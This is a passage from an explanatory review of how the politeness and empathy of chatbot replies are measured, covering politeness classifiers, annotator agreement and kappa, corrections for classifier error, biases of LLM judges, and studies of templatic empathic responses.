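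PAL's scheme has no neutral level either, so a plain question such as "Which bank was it?" has to count as polite or impolite. Three annotators later checked every label and corrected the ones they thought wrong. This made the final labels better than the cut-offs alone would give, but the annotators still had to use the same three levels.

### Wikipedia requests and counselling replies

Sudhof (2014) warns in the documentation for *Stanford Politeness API*, the public release of the classifier's code, that its predictions will be less accurate on anything other than requests. Counsellors make requests, but much of what they write is reassurance, information or a description of what the client feels.

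Some of the cues are probably misleading in counselling. A sentence that starts with "you" is often an accusation on Wikipedia, but in counselling it is often a reflection of feelings, such as "You sound embarrassed that he came", and "embarrassed" may well count as a negative word too. Direct questions lower the rating of a request, but a counsellor has to ask what happened and when. ELIZA's "Please go on" starts with the less polite kind of "please". The word "sorry" may instead raise a reply's politeness score wrongly, because Wikipedia editors use it to apologise for an imposition, while counsellors use it to express sympathy.

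Bothe and Wermter (2022), in *Conversational Analysis of Daily Dialog Data using Polite Emotional Dialogue Acts*, used a newer model, trained partly on the Stanford data, to score the politeness of about 103,000 utterances of everyday dialogue from 1 to 5. "OK! Thank you very much!" received 4.63 and "Get out of my store, you jerk!" received 1.37, which are plausible scores. But "Mike, you're late again", which annotators had labelled as angry, received 2.95, almost the same as "My rear bumper is messed up" at 2.94. A scorer like this can pick out thanks and insults, but its scores are least informative in the middle of the scale, where most of a counselling chatbot's replies will fall. Such a chatbot often thanks people but almost never insults them.

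### Counting strategies instead of scoring

Another approach is to record which politeness strategies a reply uses. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, did this for people and language models in the same situations. In each of 208 scenarios, someone has just performed or made something, such as a presentation or a poem, and asks for an opinion. The scenario gives the true opinion of the person replying, rated from zero to three hearts. Three quarters of the scenarios also state a goal, which is to be informative, to make the other person feel good, or both.

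The first test had models choose from eight fixed answers, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible", and compared their choices with those of people in an earlier experiment. The larger models' choices were mostly closer to people's. Like people, the best-fitting open model tended to call a bad performance "not terrible" when trying to be both kind and informative. But the models sometimes still softened the verdict when the goal was only to inform.

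For the main experiment, 156 people wrote 624 free replies, and three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote another 624 between them. Another 156 people then compared pairs of replies and preferred the model's to the human's 66% of the time. The preference was strongest when the goal was to inform (72%) and weakest when there was no stated goal (58%). Evaluators could also tell which of two replies suited the stated goal, and did so more often for the models' replies than for the human ones, so the models weren't just writing pleasant replies regardless of the goal.

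To find out how the replies differed, Zhao and Hawkins labelled every politeness marker with Brown and Levinson's strategies. People and models both relied mainly on positive politeness, such as compliments, and negative politeness, such as hedging. Both gave more compliments as the true opinion improved. People also hedged less, but the models kept hedging even when the opinion was good. Zhao and Hawkins worry that a listener may mistake hedged praise for polite criticism, though they did not test this.

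The strategies don't explain which replies evaluators preferred, since the mix in those replies was not significantly different from the mix in the rejected ones. A classifier could tell human replies from model replies with about 83% accuracy, but preferred replies from rejected ones with only about 54%, barely better than chance. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that evaluators sometimes ignored the scenario and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. If so, the 66% doesn't show that the models were better at fitting their politeness to each situation.

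GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed the labels, and the researchers then checked every one and corrected those they thought wrong. They measured the distance between sets of labels on a scale where 0 means an identical mix of strategies. The distance was 0.023 between human and model replies, and 0.073, about three times as large, between GPT-4.1's labels and the corrected ones. A study that relied on GPT-4.1 alone could easily have reported a difference that came from the labelling, although some mistakes would cancel out if GPT-4.1 made the same ones on both human and model replies.

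### Labelling what an utterance does

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, the November 2026 study of social-deduction agents, handled this problem more carefully. The agents play Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify the secret werewolves among them. The researchers took 13 utterances from games and had a language model rewrite each one using each of Brown and Levinson's four strategies, which gave 52 items. Two of the researchers then labelled the items without knowing which strategy the model had aimed for.

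Two raters chose the same politeness strategy for 43 of the 52 rewrites, a kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. A politeness label doesn't show whether the listener could still tell what the speaker wanted, and the raters agreed much less about whether a rewrite had kept the original meaning, with a kappa of only 0.14. Both judged the meaning intact in just 1 of the 13 off-record rewrites, which only hint.

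The study also used an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assign labels. The prompt requires the judge to first name what the utterance does, such as accusing someone, and then decide whether the speaker does it directly, warmly, with softening or by hinting. The judge must also not rely on surface markers alone, because an accusation that opens with "Interesting that" or ends with "isn't it?" is still an accusation. On the 43 items where the researchers agreed with each other, the judge gave the same label as they did 91% of the time.

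The judge did worse on Zhao and Hawkins's data, with 70% agreement, and it recognised only one of 14 off-record replies. This is because Zhao and Hawkins's labels took into account the speaker's true opinion, so "It was not good" could count as a hint at something harsher. The judge had only the words, which are a plain statement. Neither label is clearly wrong, but percentages from the two studies can't be compared.

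In ordinary games, the judge labelled 88% of utterances as bald on record, meaning direct and unsoftened. It tends to miss hints, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. These agents ran on a DeepSeek model, so the contrast with the hedging in Zhao and Hawkins's experiment could come from the model or the setting. Either way, a politeness rate measured in one kind of conversation is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

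### Other languages and cultures

Much of what the Stanford raters considered polite carries over to other languages. In *TyDiP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) had native speakers rate Wikipedia requests in nine languages, including Hindi, Korean, Russian and Hungarian. A multilingual model trained only on the English ratings could tell the most polite quarter of requests from the least polite quarter with 81% accuracy on average, but only 67% in Russian. For Hindi, it was about as accurate on the original requests (87%) as on machine translations into English (88%). This is mildly reassuring for PAL, whose crime-victim conversations are translations from Hindi.

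Single markers are less reliable. Requests with a word for "please" received above-average politeness ratings in every language except Spanish. Srinivasan and Choi warn that such exceptions may be errors, because they translated the word lists automatically. *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) also notes that some features of the Stanford corpus do not apply to other languages.

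The clearest cultural failure concerns taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." The passenger should insist on paying, so "That's very kind, thank you so much!" is the wrong answer, although almost any politeness classifier would rate it polite. Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) wrote 450 role-play scenarios of this sort for *We Politely Insist* and tested five models on them. A standard classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but where taarof was expected, only 41.7% of its replies did what Persian custom requires. That was about the same as the rate for people with no Iranian background (42.3%) and well below the rate for native speakers (81.8%).

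The models could do better than these results suggest. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues put the scenarios in Persian instead of English, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 33 points and DeepSeek V3's by 32. With further training, the small Llama model reached 79.5% on a held-out set of scenarios, close to native speakers' accuracy. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better without such help. The measure would still be flawed, because the classifier scores wording, while politeness in the taxi depends on whether the passenger offers to pay. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the gap as a reminder to check construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to.

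### Politeness without empathy

A reply can be polite without being empathetic, and the reverse. Here are two possible replies to the user who failed the driving test:

- "Thank you so much for your message. I'm afraid I'm unable to discuss personal matters, but could I please help you with anything else?"
- "Stop beating yourself up. You're embarrassed because your dad saw it happen. He'll get over it, and so will you."

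The first reply has gratitude, softening, "could" and a well-placed "please". It should score high on politeness but zero on EPITOME, because it doesn't address the user's feelings. The second begins with a command, and its next sentence begins with "you", so the Stanford classifier would probably score it low. But it names a likely feeling and the reason for it, which EPITOME counts as strong empathy. Some people would find the second reply too rough, and it might be wrong about the father, but it is specific to this user, while the first could be sent to anyone.

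Measures of politeness and empathy differ because politeness is largely about managing impositions and approval, which a speaker can do without knowing anything about the other person's state of mind. In the therapy study by Macaulay, Toukmanian and Gordon, tentative wording was almost unrelated to how much empathy judges saw in the therapist.

Politeness rates also tend to be high from the start, which leaves little room to tell systems apart. The crime-victim chatbot scored 92.54%, but the version that had only learned to imitate counsellors scored 89.1%. If two newer chatbots scored 97% and 99% on 200 utterances each, the gap would be four utterances and could easily be chance. As with empathy counts, a chatbot could reach such a rate by repeating a stock phrase such as "Thank you for sharing that".

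A high politeness rate is still useful for ruling out rudeness. Going from 97% to 99% removes two-thirds of the replies counted as impolite, which would be an improvement if those replies were insults to crime victims. But they might equally be urgent instructions such as "Leave the house now and call the police", where softening would be a mistake. Someone has to read the failing 3% to find out which they are.

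## Whether annotators agree, and what labelling errors do to a percentage

Each of these percentages is based on labels that people gave, checked or taught a classifier to give. If two careful people would label the same replies differently, the percentage depends partly on which of them did the work.

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters choose the same label, but it can mislead. In the customer-support study by Xu and Jiang, two raters agreed 90% of the time on average, yet their average kappa was only 0.615. The formula for kappa explains the difference:

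κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Together, the two averages imply a chance agreement of about 75%. Chance agreement is high when labels are rare. If two raters each marked a random 15% of utterances as sympathetic, they would agree on about 75% of all utterances, nearly always because neither had marked the utterance.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. The penalty is 1 when two annotators rate the same response 4 and 5, and 16 when they rate it 1 and 5.

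### Experts, crowdworkers and language models

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared how experts, crowdworkers and language models judge the same 200 conversations, in which one person describes a problem and a supporter responds. The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four datasets and used each dataset's own questions, 21 across the four.

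| Framework | Conversations | Questions | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Crowdworkers chat about an upsetting situation | Three: empathy, relevance and fluency | 1 to 5 |
| EPITOME | Posts and responses from mental health forums on Reddit | Three: emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations | 0 to 2 |
| Perceived Empathy | A person describes a situation and a stranger writes back | Nine, such as how understood or cared for the person would feel | 1 to 7 |
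| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats about a problem at work | Six, including faults such as dismissing emotions | 1 to 5 |

The experts were three of the paper's authors: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Each expert answered every question, giving 1,050 ratings. The language models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They performed similarly, and the main results come from Gemini.

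The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini. Crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less, with a median of 0.33 (the paper's discussion gives 0.20). They also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with another single expert, but they compared Gemini with the median of all three. A median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to agree with, and the comparison doesn't show that Gemini is a slightly better judge than an expert. Gemini also had more help than the crowdworkers, because its prompt included a long guide to empathic listening and three examples that the experts had scored.

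People wrote all the supportive replies in the sample, so the results may not hold for chatbots. Chatbots' replies tend to be more fluent and more uniformly sympathetic, and a judge that can tell a clumsy human reply from a good one may not be able to tell two polished replies apart.

### Visible behaviour and understanding

Agreement, measured by kappa, varied by question from 0.11 to 0.84 between pairs of experts and from 0.17 to 0.86 between the experts and Gemini.

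| What the raters judged | Framework | Between experts (median) | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Explorations | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Encouraging elaboration | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Making the person feel understood | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Emotional reactions | EPITOME | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Dismissing emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.49 | 0.17 |
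| Demonstrating understanding | Lend an Ear | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Interpretations | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Fluency | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Each value comes from only 50 conversations, so small differences between rows probably mean little. Agreement on fluency may be low because most replies were easy to read, which leaves raters few real differences to agree on.

Overall, experts agreed well on behaviour that anyone can point to in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. They agreed much less on whether a reply communicates an understanding of the person. This is unfortunate because understanding is much closer to attunement than the number of questions is.

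The 0.29 for interpretations comes from three experts compared in pairs, with kappas of 0.26, 0.29 and 0.62. Two of them agreed fairly well, and the third often disagreed with both. The experts seem to have had two different ideas of what counts as an interpretation, rather than to have been guessing.

Differences between annotators can change a percentage a great deal. In the EPITOME conversations, crowdworkers found strong interpretations in 50% of cases and experts in only 20%. In one conversation, a responder writes that being alone is difficult and mentions having reconnected with an old friend. The experts counted the first remark as a weak interpretation because it only paraphrases the situation. The crowdworker found a strong interpretation and cited the mention of the old friend as the reason.

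Sharma and colleagues collected these crowd labels when they built EPITOME. The eight annotators had up to an hour of training, and one person labelled each response. A classifier trained on such labels will learn the generous standard, and could count more than twice as many strong interpretations as these experts would.

The labels may also explain a conflict between studies. In 2024, Xu and Jiang found that GPT-4 did poorly on EPITOME's Reddit data compared with classifiers trained for the task, but they scored it against the crowd labels. In the later study, Gemini's kappa for explorations was 0.76 against the experts and only 0.31 against the crowd. A model can therefore score poorly because the labels are bad, although GPT-4 may also have been a worse judge than Gemini.

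People may still be able to label understanding reliably. The experts had only a brief overview and the questions, whereas communication researchers normally write a detailed coding guide and practise until they agree. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. They cite another scheme for rating supportive talk, in which trained annotators reached 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

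### Overlapping scores, and agreement without validity

Experts agreed reasonably well (0.60) on how understood the person would feel, which seems to break the pattern. But they may have been agreeing about something more general. Kumar and colleagues tested how well the other scores in a framework predict each score, using the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

A variance inflation factor (VIF) of 10 means that the other scores account for 90% of a score's variation (R² = 0.9). The VIF was above 10 for all three Empathetic Dialogues questions and for eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions.

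An expert who thought a reply would make someone feel understood nearly always thought it would also make them feel accepted, seen and cared for. These feelings may go together, or raters may form one overall impression and enter it nine times. The ratings don't show which, but a chatbot that beats another on all of these scores may have only one advantage. To separate the scores, researchers would need replies on which they should differ, such as a warm reply that misreads the feeling or a blunt one that gets it right.

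Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a label measures empathy. If raters all follow the rule "any reply containing 'sorry' is empathetic", their kappa will be 1, however badly the replies fit what the user said.

One way to check the validity of annotators' ratings is to compare them with ratings from the people who received the replies. For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, the people who had described their problems also rated the responses. The experts' ratings barely agreed with the recipients' (median kappa 0.11), while the crowdworkers' agreed somewhat more (0.33). Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowdworkers were both being generous, which would make their ratings similar without any shared insight. Weighted kappa also falls when one rater is consistently stricter, even if both rank the replies in the same order. An expert's score is therefore a poor substitute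 for the recipient's, though the two may still have agreed on which replies were best.

### How errors change a percentage

Suppose now that researchers have settled on a standard, and that a classifier applies it imperfectly. Its sensitivity is the share of truly empathetic utterances that it labels empathetic. Its specificity is the share of plain utterances that it correctly labels as plain. The utterances it counts as empathetic are the empathetic ones it catches plus the plain ones it gets wrong:

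observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Two hypothetical chatbots, A and B, each write 1,000 utterances, of which 400 are truly empathetic. A classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.90 for A and 0.82 for B.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic utterances that the classifier catches | 0.90 × 400 = 360 | 0.90 × 400 = 360 |
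| Plain utterances that it labels empathetic | 0.10 × 600 = 60 | 0.18 × 600 = 108 |
| Observed rate | 42.0% | 46.8% |
| True rate | 40% | 40% |

B appears to lead by 4.8 points, even though the chatbots are equally empathetic. That lead is almost as large as the five-point gap between the crime-victim chatbot and its predecessor. Even if A were truly empathetic 44% of the time, it would score only 45.2% and still appear less empathetic than B.

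Specificity could easily differ in this way. B might begin its practical questions with "Thank you for sharing that", and the classifier might wrongly label the phrase as empathy.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that labelling errors make a low true rate come out too high, because there are many utterances without empathy to mislabel, and a high true rate come out too low. When sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the error changes direction at a true rate of 50%. A chatbot that never expressed empathy would score 10%, and one that always did would score 90%.

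To undo the errors, one can rearrange the formula, as Rogan and Gladen did in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For chatbot A, this gives (0.42 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 40%. For B, it gives (0.468 − 0.18) / 0.72, also 40%. But this works only if researchers measure the classifier's error rates separately for each chatbot. If they measured them on A and reused them for B, B's corrected rate would be (0.468 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 46%. The correction would then widen the false gap between the chatbots from 4.8 points to 6.

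Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this problem when two language models judged two smaller models' answers to exam questions. In biology, both judges were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put the wrong one ahead with high confidence. The closer the correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is to zero, the more the correction magnifies any mistake. If the denominator differs between two systems, they shouldn't share a correction.

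The formula can also reveal that the assumed error rates are wrong. Suppose that a classifier labels 92.5% of a chatbot's utterances as polite, and that its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.90 on human text. The corrected rate is:

(0.925 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 103.1%

An estimate that 103% of a chatbot's utterances are polite is impossible. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the classifier should label at most 90% of them polite, even if they all are. In a sample of 100 utterances, the 2.5 points above that limit could be due to chance. In a sample of 1,000 they almost certainly aren't, so the error rates measured on human text don't hold for this chatbot. Its politeness may be easier to recognise, or it may use more of the phrases that the classifier wrongly labels polite. Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at 0% and 100%, which is reasonable, but a reader who saw only "100%"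 would miss the sign that the error rates may not apply.

The classifier's error rates are also estimates. If researchers measured them for chatbot A on 100 empathetic and 100 plain utterances labelled by people, the chatbot's corrected rate would be 40%, plus or minus about 6.5 points. If they ignored the classifier's errors, the margin would be only about 3 points, but the rate would be wrong. Classifying more chatbot text would narrow the corrected rate's margin a little, but eventually only more human labels would narrow it further.

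Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth and assume that people agree or have a way to resolve disputes. For empathy, this assumption is the weakest step in the method. When crowdworkers find strong interpretations in 50% of conversations and experts find them in 20%, the formula can bring a classifier's result closer to either group's, but it provides no basis for choosing between them.

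### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use an LLM judge instead of a trained classifier. One advantage is that they can tell the judge to discount stock phrases. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, used a five-point scale on which "generic sympathy" earns a 2 and a 5 requires an "emotionally precise" reply. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sentipolis*, a simulated community of 25 AI agents, told their judges not to reward "Sorry to hear that" unless the speaker also shows that they understand the specific situation. Their instructions also warned against flattery, claims about feelings that the text doesn't support, and sympathy that gets in the way of a practical request.

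The instructions for Shi and colleagues' judge come much closer to measuring attunement than EPITOME does. The generic reply to the failed driving test should score 4 out of 6 on EPITOME and about 2 out of 5 with this judge.

Shi and colleagues tested five prompts for using language models as judges and kept the one that best matched human ratings of counselling replies, with a weighted kappa of 0.764. That figure is probably a little too high, because they chose the prompt using the same ratings. When the task was to pick the more empathetic of two replies to the same question, GPT-4o agreed with people on 78% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 80%, though both were less reliable when the difference was subtle. An older score for warm wording agreed with people on only 31%, so warm wording is a bad proxy for what people consider empathetic.

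However, these pairs compare an empathetic reply with a non-empathetic or neutral one. They don't test whether a judge can tell a reply fitted to the user's message from a stock one, which is the purpose of the instruction. A more direct test would pair fitted replies with stock ones, and check whether the scores change when the message is replaced with a different user's.

In *Sentipolis*, human raters agreed less about empathy (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575) than about the other four qualities with reported figures (0.737 to 0.871). The three LLM judges ranked the systems' empathy very similarly, with an average correlation of 0.91. But ranking systems is easier than scoring single conversations, and judges that share a bias will also agree.

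#### Generous scores

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) found such a shared bias. Three people with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated replies to 1,000 mental health conversations. On a five-point scale, every judge rated empathy higher than the humans did, by 0.58 to 0.82 points. Of the seven qualities in the study, empathy had the largest average inflation.

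The judges were better at ranking the systems. For empathy, they scored 0.84 to 0.91 on a measure of whether they put the systems in the same order as the humans did, but only 0.29 to 0.50 on a stricter measure that also requires their ratings to be at the same level. Even the ranking result is uncertain, because each judge rated only nine systems. For GPT-4o, the 95% interval ran from 0.33 to 0.89.

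A judge that adds more than half a point to its ratings may be good enough for choosing the better of two quite different chatbots, but not for reporting that a chatbot is empathetic 80% of the time. If "empathetic" means a rating of at least 4, the judge will count many replies as empathetic that should have been rated below 4.

More worryingly, the model judges in Kumar and colleagues' study rarely detected when a supporter had dismissed someone's feelings. The experts' median kappa for this was 0.49, but Gemini's agreement with them was 0.17. In further tests with all three models and two styles of prompt, it was between 0.05 and 0.14. Dismissals may have been uncommon in the sample, which tends to lower kappa, but the experts' kappa was much higher on the same sample. A count from these judges could therefore miss some of the replies that would hurt people most. The models date from 2024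 and 2025, and newer ones may be better.

#### Length and self-preference

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that when LLM judges scored answers to one set of medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 points higher and a rank 1.31 places better. It compared answers to the same question scored by the same judge, and adjusted for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position in the list. Longer answers may sometimes deserve their higher scores, so this may not all be bias. The association was stronger in simulated conversations, with gains of up to 1.23 points.

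A judge may also be biased towards its own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias even when judges had to follow a rubric. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, the bias grew with length and was stronger when the judge identified the text as its own. If GPT both writes and scores the sympathetic phrases, some of the score may reflect familiarity. Badawi and colleagues excluded each judge's ratings of its own replies, and Fu and colleagues used judges from three companies.

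There is less direct evidence on warmth. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a "sentiment bias", in which a judge prefers a certain emotional tone and undervalues neutral answers that are more accurate. The inflated empathy ratings are consistent with this bias, but they could also come from judges scoring leniently in general.

A judge that works for one chatbot may fail for another. *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, found that Gemini's judgements largely matched human ratings of smaller models' replies but had clear limitations on GPT's. As with a specificity that differs between chatbots, the remedy is to have people label some of each system's replies.

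### What to report with a percentage

A percentage of empathetic or polite utterances needs five other pieces of information.

The percentage depends on whether the unit is a reply or a sentence. If every reply has four sentences and only the first is empathetic, the chatbot is empathetic in 100% of its replies but 25% of its sentences.

Readers also need the label's definition, including any cut-off and whether raters saw the user's message.

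Studies should report kappa or a similar measure of rater agreement for each label, because an average can hide a label on which people hardly agree. Accuracy-style scores are easy to inflate. Kumar and colleagues compared one expert's ratings of how accepted a person would feel with the crowd's, using F1, a score that accounts for both missed labels and false alarms. F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 out of 100, depending on where they split the seven-point scale into yes and no.

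Sensitivity and specificity should be estimated from the system's own text, and the margin of error should include the uncertainty from both the sample of replies and the estimates of these two rates. Utterances from the same conversation aren't independent, so if the sample includes several, the calculation should treat the conversation as the unit.

For chatbot A, a full report might look like this:

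| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | One sentence from each of 1,000 conversations |
| Definition | "Empathetic" means that the sentence responds to a feeling the user has expressed or clearly implied; raters see the user's message |
| Agreement | Two raters labelled 200 sentences independently; kappa 0.70 |
| Classifier error | Sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.90, from 100 empathetic and 100 plain sentences by this chatbot |
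| Result and uncertainty | Observed 42%; corrected 40%, with a 95% interval of about 33% to 47% |

To claim that chatbot B is more empathetic, the researchers would have to measure the classifier's errors on B's sentences too.

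## What studies of wording show about scripted replies

A percentage of empathetic utterances doesn't show what each utterance does or what order they come in. If a chatbot takes everyone through the same steps, those steps should be visible in its wording. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, looked for such steps in 3,265 replies by six language models and 1,290 by people. They found a sequence that fits most of the models' replies and far fewer of the people's.

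### Ten tactics

Gueorguieva and colleagues drew up a list of "tactics" from research on empathy and social support, and revised it while three raters worked through real replies. The examples below show the tactics in replies to the user who failed a driving test while a parent waited. Letters mark the seven tactics that appear in the template.

| Tactic | Letter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry to hear that." |
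| Empowerment | E | "You'll get there." |
| Validation | V | "Anyone would be upset." |
| Paraphrasing | P | "So your dad had taken the day off for it." |
| Reappraisal | R | "One bad morning doesn't make you a bad driver." |
| Advice | A | "Book a lesson on the part that went wrong." |
| Information | I | "Test centres often have cancellations." |
| Self-disclosure | – | "I cried after my second test." |
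| Assistance | – | "I can help you plan your practice." |
| Questioning | – | "What did your dad say afterwards?" |

Advice and information count as empathic tactics here, although EPITOME scores both as zero. Each phrase can have only one tactic, so a sentence may need to be split. In "It's understandable that you're embarrassed", the first three words are validation and the rest is paraphrasing. Consecutive uses of the same tactic count once, so a list of five tips counts as one use of advice.

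### The two samples

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family and friends, work and school, travel, and mental health | 1,000 posts from seven Reddit forums |
| Human replies | 290, by 27 freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field | 1,000, each the top-voted comment of at least 100 words |
| Model replies | 303, by GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 | 2,962, by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 |
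| Labelling | Three human raters for 100 replies, then one of them for the rest | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The three raters agreed well on the 100 replies they all labelled (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78). To check Claude, Gueorguieva and colleagues had it label the Study 1 replies and compared its labels with the human ones. Its average F1 was 0.70 out of 1. It was good at spotting offers of assistance (0.91) and advice (0.84), but poor at spotting validation (0.59) and reappraisal (0.45).

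### Reading the template

The template uses regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to search text for patterns. Each reply first becomes a string of letters, one for each tactic. Most model replies begin like this:

^X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

The ^ marks the start of the reply. A question mark means that the item is optional, square brackets mean "any of these", and a plus sign means "one or more". So the reply may open with an expression of emotion, and then paraphrases and validates in any order. After an optional expression of emotion or empowerment, it moves on to advice, information or more paraphrasing. The longest version of the template adds two more rounds:

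[VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+

Gueorguieva and colleagues illustrate the template with GPT-4 Turbo's reply to someone whose rage over a video game had led to self-harm. The table quotes or summarises the parts of the reply that match it.

| Part of the reply | Tactic | Part of the template |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm really sorry to hear that" | Emotional expression | X? |
| The user feels intense rage and frustration | Paraphrasing | [PV]+ |
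| "It's understandable to" | Validation | [PV]+ |
| The user feels passionate about the game | Paraphrasing | [PV]+ |
| "but it's concerning that" | Emotional expression | [XE]? |
| The rage is leading to extreme reactions and self-harm | Paraphrasing | [AIP]+ |
| Recognising the problem is an important first step | Validation | [VXER]+ |
| Set time limits, breathe deeply, take exercise | Advice, with information | [AIP]+ |
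| It's just a game, and it's okay to lose | Reappraisal | [VXER]+ |
| Talk to someone you trust, consider a therapist | Advice, with information | [AIP]+ |

The reply then carries on for a few lines that the template doesn't cover.

Two percentages describe how well a template fits. Coverage across responses is the share of replies that match it. Coverage within responses is the average share of a matching reply that the template accounts for. If a reply has ten tactics and the template matches the first four, coverage within that reply is 40%. Coverage within the video-game reply is 80.8%.

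| Writers | Opening: across | Opening: within | Longest template: across | Longest template: within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: freelancers | 61.0% | 46.7% | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| Study 1: GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 50.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Study 1: Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 58.3% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Study 1: Qwen2.5 | 91.1% | 60.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Study 2: Reddit users | 11.7% | 44.8% | 6.4% | 90.3% |
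| Study 2: GPT-4o | 71.9% | 49.8% | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Study 2: Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 55.1% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Study 2: Qwen3 | 61.9% | 35.6% | 59.9% | 81.1% |

The longest template therefore matched 83% to 90% of model replies in Study 1 and 60% to 83% in Study 2, against 40.3% and 6.4% of human replies. (These figures include shorter replies that end exactly where one of the template's earlier stages ends.)

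### How strict the template is

After the opening, the template accepts the seven tactics in the groups [VXER] and [AIP] in any order, because any sequence of them can be split into alternating runs from the two groups. A reply that matches the opening fails the rest of the template only if a question, a personal story or an offer of help appears too early. That is presumably why the freelancers' match rate falls from 61.0% for the opening to 40.3% for the longest template.

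A reply can match the longest template without giving advice or information, because paraphrasing can fill the same slot. Llama 3.3 gave advice in 54.6% of its replies and information in 19.6%, so at most 74.2% contained either one, but 82.9% matched the template.

These models nearly always start by describing or validating the user's situation, then mostly avoid asking questions, talking about themselves or offering to do something. The pattern is still real, but it is looser than the ten-step script the notation suggests.

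### Which tactics the models used

In Study 1, all three models paraphrased in at least 97% of their replies, validated in at least 90% and gave advice in at least 89%. The freelancers also paraphrased (91.0%) and gave advice (88.6%) in most of theirs. A typical model reply contained about as many different tactics as a freelancer's (5.1 to 5.5, compared with 5.5), but the models used the same tactics again and again.

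Questions appeared in 5.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 10.9% of Llama 3.1's and about 1% of Qwen2.5's. None of the three models' replies disclosed a personal experience, while 17.2% of the freelancers' replies did. The lack of questions is a fairer criticism than the lack of disclosure, because a reply can ask what happened next without drawing on personal experience, which the models don't have.

The models in Study 2 still paraphrased and validated in about 90% or more of their replies, but they gave advice less often. The advice rate was 96.0% for GPT-4 Turbo and 55.2% for GPT-4o. The posts and the labelling method had changed along with the models, so it's hard to know what caused the drop.

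The human replies changed far more. The Reddit users told a personal story in 68.2% of their comments, and they paraphrased, validated and advised less than the freelancers, who were psychology graduates. In Study 1, the models' tactic rates correlated with the freelancers' at 0.94 to 0.98. The freelancers' rates correlated with the Reddit users' at only 0.37.

### Limits of the comparison

Neither human sample represents how people usually comfort one another, so it is difficult to tell from them how formulaic people are. The freelancers were paid to write the best empathetic reply they could, as if to a close friend. The Reddit comments were the most popular ones of at least 100 words, which probably favours people with a good story to tell.

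Gueorguieva and colleagues fitted the template to Study 1, so its success there was partly guaranteed. It also worked well in Study 2, a fairer test with new posts and newer models. But they don't report a template fitted to the Reddit comments. If many of those comments follow their own pattern, such as "that happened to me, and here is what I did", a template designed around the models would miss it.

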